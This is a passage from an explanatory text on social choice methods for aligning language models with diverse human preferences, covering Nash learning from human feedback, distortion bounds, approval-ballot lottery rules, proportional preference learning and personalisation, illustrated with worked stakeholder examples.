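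The lottery can also change abruptly when preferences shift slightly. Suppose some of those who rank option 3 first change their minds about options 1 and 2, until only 50.1% of people prefer option 1 to option 2. The lottery is then about 55% option 1 and 44% option 2. If the 50.1% falls to 49.9%, option 2 beats both other options and gets 100%.

Exact copies of an option do not affect how much weight the other options get in the lottery, which is an advantage over the Borda count. But Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can change the lottery, however close they are to the original.

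### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback*, from Google DeepMind researchers, applies the same game to language models. The developer trains a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, instead of giving each response a reward. The policy then plays against versions of itself and learns to produce responses that win as often as possible. For a single prompt with finitely many responses and no penalty for departing from the base model, the result is a maximal lottery.

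Some researchers hope that Nash learning will preserve diversity. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, assuming no exact ties, it settles on a single response if and only if that response beats every other by a majority. This can happen even when majority preferences form a cycle among three responses, because a fourth may beat all three. When the policy does mix responses, it uses at least three, so it never splits its answers when only two are available.

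They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a response that beats all the others becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows. With three annotators, the probability that one exists shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and with any even number of annotators, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. They conclude that Nash learning can probably preserve minority preferences without a bonus for variety.

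This conclusion is too optimistic for questions that divide people into camps. The calculation assumes that all annotators draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, and that no response is overwhelmingly more attractive than another. Suppose instead that 60% of people prefer any answer that follows A to any answer that follows B, and 40% prefer the reverse. If three wordings of A form a cycle, each still beats every wording of B, so the policy mixes those three and never produces B.

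### How much average utility a method can lose

The best argument for Nash learning concerns average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure a method by its *distortion*:

distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility that the method achieves

in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, in which an option's reward is b times its utility. The number b measures how decisive people are. With unlimited comparisons, the distortion of Nash learning is

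d = (b/2) · (1 + exp(−b)) / (1 − exp(−b))

and no method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee less when there are many options. Ordinary reward learning, which follows the Borda count, has a distortion of at most d². For large b it is at least about b, which is twice the figure for Nash learning.

| b | Nash learning | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
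| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons give little information about how much people care. Suppose b is 5, there are 100 options, and 20% of people value one of them, a, at 1 and the rest at 0. The other 80% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. When a is compared with another option, the 20% almost always choose a, but the 80% choose the other option only 62% of the time because they hardly care. As a result, a wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other option. The average utility of a is 0.2 and that of any other option is 0.08, but a method that uses only these percentages has to pick at random, so it will probably pick one of the other 99.

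The proof that Nash learning never does worse than d is short. Let U(x) be the average utility of x. The curve that turns utility gaps into choices is S-shaped, so we can bound it with straight lines, which gives

share who prefer x to y − 1/2 ≤ b · (U(x)/4 − U(y)/(4d))

The same bound holds on average for two policies. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. If we substitute the Nash policy for x and the best policy for y, the left side is at least 0, so the best policy's average utility is at most d times the Nash policy's.

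The two methods can differ much more when the policy has to stay close to a base model. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning keeps the same bound, while the distortion of ordinary reward learning can grow exponentially with b. In their example, most comparisons involve an output that the base model hardly ever produces. Fitting the rewards to that output makes them less accurate for the two that the base model does produce, so the trained policy chooses the worse of the two. The example relies on a large mismatch between the compared outputs and the base model's own, and they leave open how bad the distortion can be without one.

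Low distortion protects the average but not any particular person. For the five stakeholders, always choosing A gives the highest average, 6 points per person, compared with 5.2 for the 60/40 lottery. Nash learning always chooses A, so it has the best possible distortion even though two of the five stakeholders get nothing.

### Approval ballots

People can also mark every option they approve of. We can then measure a person's utility by the total probability the lottery gives to those options. In 2005 the economists Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong conjectured that no rule for such ballots could be efficient, strategyproof and fair at once.

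Brandt, Brandl and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, confirmed this with a very weak standard of fairness, *positive share*, which requires only that everyone approves of at least one option that gets some probability. With at least four options and six people, no rule has all three properties. Their proof works through more than 300 profiles. The result holds even if the rule only has to prevent lies that would put all the probability on options the liar approves.

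They compare three rules that each satisfy two of the conditions:

- The *utilitarian rule* gives all the probability to the option with the most approvals. It is efficient and strategyproof but can leave people with nothing.
- The *conditional utilitarian rule* divides the probability equally among the people and gives each person's part to whichever of their approved options has the most approvals overall. It is strategyproof and gives everyone a positive share but is not always efficient.
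- The *Nash rule* maximises the product of everyone's utilities. It is efficient and gives everyone a positive share but is not strategyproof.

The first two rules split the probability equally among tied options. One of Brandt and colleagues' examples has five people and four options, which we can call P, Q, R and S. The first person approves P and R, the second P and S, the third Q and R, the fourth Q and S, and the fifth only P. The last three columns show each person's utility.

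| Rule | Lottery | First and second | Third and fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | P 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Conditional utilitarian | P 60%, Q 20%, R 10%, S 10% | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Nash | P 60%, Q 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The conditional utilitarian lottery is inefficient here, because a lottery of 70% P and 30% Q would raise the fifth person's utility to 70% and leave everyone else's unchanged. Yet each of the four options is efficient on its own, since no option has all of another's supporters plus at least one more. According to *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022), five is the smallest number of people for which a lottery over efficient options can be inefficient with approval ballots.

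Under the Nash rule, by contrast, the first person gains by lying. If they hide their approval of P and mark only R, the rule gives P and R one third each and Q and S one sixth each, which raises the first person's true utility from 60% to 67%. The lie works because the others' approvals keep P's probability high while the first person's ballot raises R's.

In return, the Nash rule guarantees groups much more than a positive share. If k of n people approve exactly the same options, each of them gets a utility of at least k/n. To see why, suppose we shrink every probability by a tiny fraction ε and give the freed weight to one option the group approves. The sum of the logarithms of everyone's utilities falls by nε from the shrinking and rises by ε times the sum of 1/u over that option's supporters, where u is each supporter's utility. The Nash rule maximizes the sum of logarithms, so the change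 cannot increase it, and the sum of 1/u is therefore at most n. The group contributes k/u to that sum, so u is at least k/n for its members. *Fair mixing* (2017) singles out the Nash and conditional utilitarian rules as especially desirable where protecting minorities matters most.

If three of our five stakeholders approve only A and the other two approve only B, the Nash rule maximises p³ · (1 − p)², where p is the probability of A. The maximum is at p = 0.6, which gives a 60/40 lottery between A and B. If all five also approve C, putting everything on C gives everyone the maximum utility of 100%, so the Nash rule and the other two rules all do that. Unlike random dictatorship, these rules can select a compromise that is nobody's favourite.

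However, an approval ballot treats C, worth 4 points, the same as a favourite worth 10. If one of the three who favour A leaves C off their ballot, the Nash rule gives A one third and C two thirds, which raises that person's expected points from 4 to 6. This is a lie only if they find C acceptable, which nobody else can check.

### Proportional shares without asking for favourites

A developer who wants proportional shares usually has only pairwise comparisons to work with. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, object that neither ordinary reward learning nor Nash learning guarantees such shares, even when two responses are nearly tied. They want a method to satisfy two conditions instead:

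- Every response's probability is at least α times the share of people who rank it first. If α is 1, the shares are exactly proportional.
- If a group with a share w of the population misreports its preferences, its favourite response gets a probability of at most γ₁ · w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two constants add up to 1.

If γ₁ is 1, a group of 40% can never push its favourite above 40%. If both constants are 0.5, the limit is 70%. This restricts how far a group can get by misreporting, but it does not guarantee strategyproofness, which would make honesty each person's best choice. Random dictatorship meets both conditions perfectly, while the Borda count and maximal lotteries fail them for any choice of constants.

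Pairwise percentages are not enough to carry out a random dictatorship. Suppose half of the people rank X over Y over Z and the other half rank Z over Y over X. Every comparison is split 50/50, and Y is nobody's favourite. If instead half rank Y over X over Z and half rank Z over X over Y, every comparison is still split 50/50, but half of the people like Y best.

Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares of first choices are compatible with the comparisons. People who rank a response first prefer it to every rival, so their share cannot exceed the response's lowest win rate. For the five stakeholders, this limits A to 60%, B to 40% and C to 40%. Dividing the probability in proportion to these limits would give A 43% and B and C 29% each. A and B would each keep about 71% of their proportional shares, and C would get the rest because, based on the comparisons alone, it could be somebody's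 favourite. Kim and colleagues can also adjust their method gradually towards choosing the response that beats all the others, if there is one.

Another approach is to learn several reward functions instead of one. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe ensembles that are *pairwise calibrated*. In such an ensemble, for any two responses, the fraction of reward functions that rank the first higher matches the fraction of annotators who prefer it. For the five stakeholders, one suitable ensemble gives 60% of the weight to a reward function that ranks A over C over B and 40% to one that ranks B over C over A. The method doesn't require information about who made which comparison or which groups exist. Shapira and colleagues report that small ensembles can be approximately calibrated, and that they match people's choices better than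 a single reward function does.

But calibration does not reveal people's actual preferences. In the example with X, Y and Z, an ensemble that treats Y as half the population's favourite would match every comparison even if nobody ranked Y first. A developer who sampled from this ensemble would return Y half the time and never return X, even though half the people might like X best.

### Fitting a lottery into one model

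A developer can run a lottery without switching between several models, whether they collect everyone's favourites or estimate them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that a single model can give every person the same benefit as a random dictatorship would, or come as close as we like, if each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the outcome. The paper summarises a model by its *impact*, a list of how much the model's choices raise or lower each feature on average compared with choosing at random. Applying a person's weights to this list and adding up the results gives their benefit from the model.

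The set of attainable impacts is convex, so any average of several models' impacts is also the impact of some single model, at least approximately. A random dictatorship's expected impact is such an average. With one choice between A and B, the single model has a reward gap of ln 1.5 and so picks A 60% of the time. With many questions, the single model gives each person the same average benefit as the lottery, although its probabilities on a particular question may differ from the lottery's.

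The same paper finds that ordinary reward learning can amount to a random dictatorship. If a model chooses between pairs of responses with the probabilities that the fitted rewards predict, and the mix of questions is the same in use as in training, its impact is the same as if a randomly chosen annotator had made each choice. This matches the earlier 60/40 split for an even base model at β = 1, before stronger optimisation favours the majority.

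The drawback of random dictatorship is that it ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose one of ten people values x at 100 and y at 0, and the other nine value y at 1 and x at 0. The draw picks y nine times in ten, so the expected total is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 9 = 18.1 points. Always choosing x would give 100, and tossing a coin would give 54.5. The paper proves that, when we measure benefits relative to a coin toss, there is no limit to how much random dictatorship can lose.

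A designer can instead maximise the total while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. For the five stakeholders, guaranteeing each 4 expected points gives the 60/40 lottery again. The two stakeholders need a 40% chance of B to reach 4 points, and raising their expected points through B lowers the total less than doing so through C. The total falls from 30 to 26. A guarantee of 2 points gives an 80/20 lottery and a total of 28, and the highest possible guarantee, 5 points, gives an even split and a total of 25. In general, such a guarantee gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In this example, each of the two counts 1.5 times as much as each of the three, which is the weight at which A and B tie in Harsanyi's sum.

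The researchers tested these rules on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable total in all four datasets, because none had a small group with intense preferences facing a large, nearly indifferent majority. In the chatbot data, which covered 2,387 annotators, the random dictatorship left some people worse off than random choices would have, as did ordinary reward learning and the rule that maximised the total. Guaranteed minimums prevented this but lowered the average, mostly because a few people were hard to satisfy. These findings rely on preferences fitted to a short list of features, 15 for the chatbot answers, so the measured benefits omit anything those features leave out.

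### Before and after the draw

All of these guarantees apply before the draw. The two stakeholders who favour B may, without inconsistency, accept a lottery that is worth 4 points to them and still object when it picks A, which is worth 0. But if they can refuse the result, the others will expect the same right, and the lottery becomes a system of vetoes. The theorems assume that people care only about expected utility and that the result is binding, so they are not evidence that people who agree to a draw will accept losing it.

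Repetition brings the results closer to the intended shares. If each of 1,000 independent answers has a 60% chance of following A, usually between about 570 and 630 of them will. This is less reassuring for someone who asks one important question and gets one answer.

People can sometimes divide a resource instead of drawing lots. Brandt and colleagues point out that their results apply equally to money and time. A 60/40 split of a budget or of the hours in a shared hall gives everyone something, as long as part of a project is still worth having.

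The group can also restrict the draw to options everyone can accept. Suppose somebody finds two milder options. The first is worth 8 points to each of the three and 3 to each of the two, and the second reverses those values. A 60/40 draw favoring the first gives each of the three an expected 6 points and each of the two an expected 5, and everyone gets at least 3 whichever option is drawn. If C is the only option everyone can accept, however, the draw will always select C.

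Proportional shares can also produce outputs that should never appear. If one person in a thousand wants a model to explain how to poison a water supply, proportional shares would produce about 1,000 such explanations in a million answers. Guaranteed minimums don't prevent this, because they limit each person's average loss, not how bad a single output can be. Factual mistakes should not get a proportional share either.

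One fix is to exclude unacceptable outputs before running the lottery. Shapira and colleagues report that developers can remove extreme reward functions from an ensemble while keeping it calibrated. But an unusual view is not necessarily dangerous, so statistics alone are not enough to decide what to exclude. Whoever decides has the same kind of priority as the Owner in the curation loop, and people whose favourites are excluded get no share.

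The developer can also avoid the draw by showing people several answers, or by *personalising* the model. If each of the five gets answers that suit them, each scores 10 points. Halpern and colleagues describe methods for personalising a model without training a separate one for each user. These methods express each user's rewards as a different mixture of a few common components, and estimate a new user's mixture from a handful of choices.

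Personalisation works best for matters that affect only the user, such as tone or length. Halpern and colleagues warn that it may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they note calls to limit it. It also cannot settle disagreements about what the model should do for other people. Someone who thinks a model should never help with a certain request will not be satisfied if it refuses only them. Separate models also do not remove the need for a shared target when there is only one thing to decide. Each of the five stakeholders could have an assistant that argues for their preferred site, but they would still have to agree on where to build the hospital.
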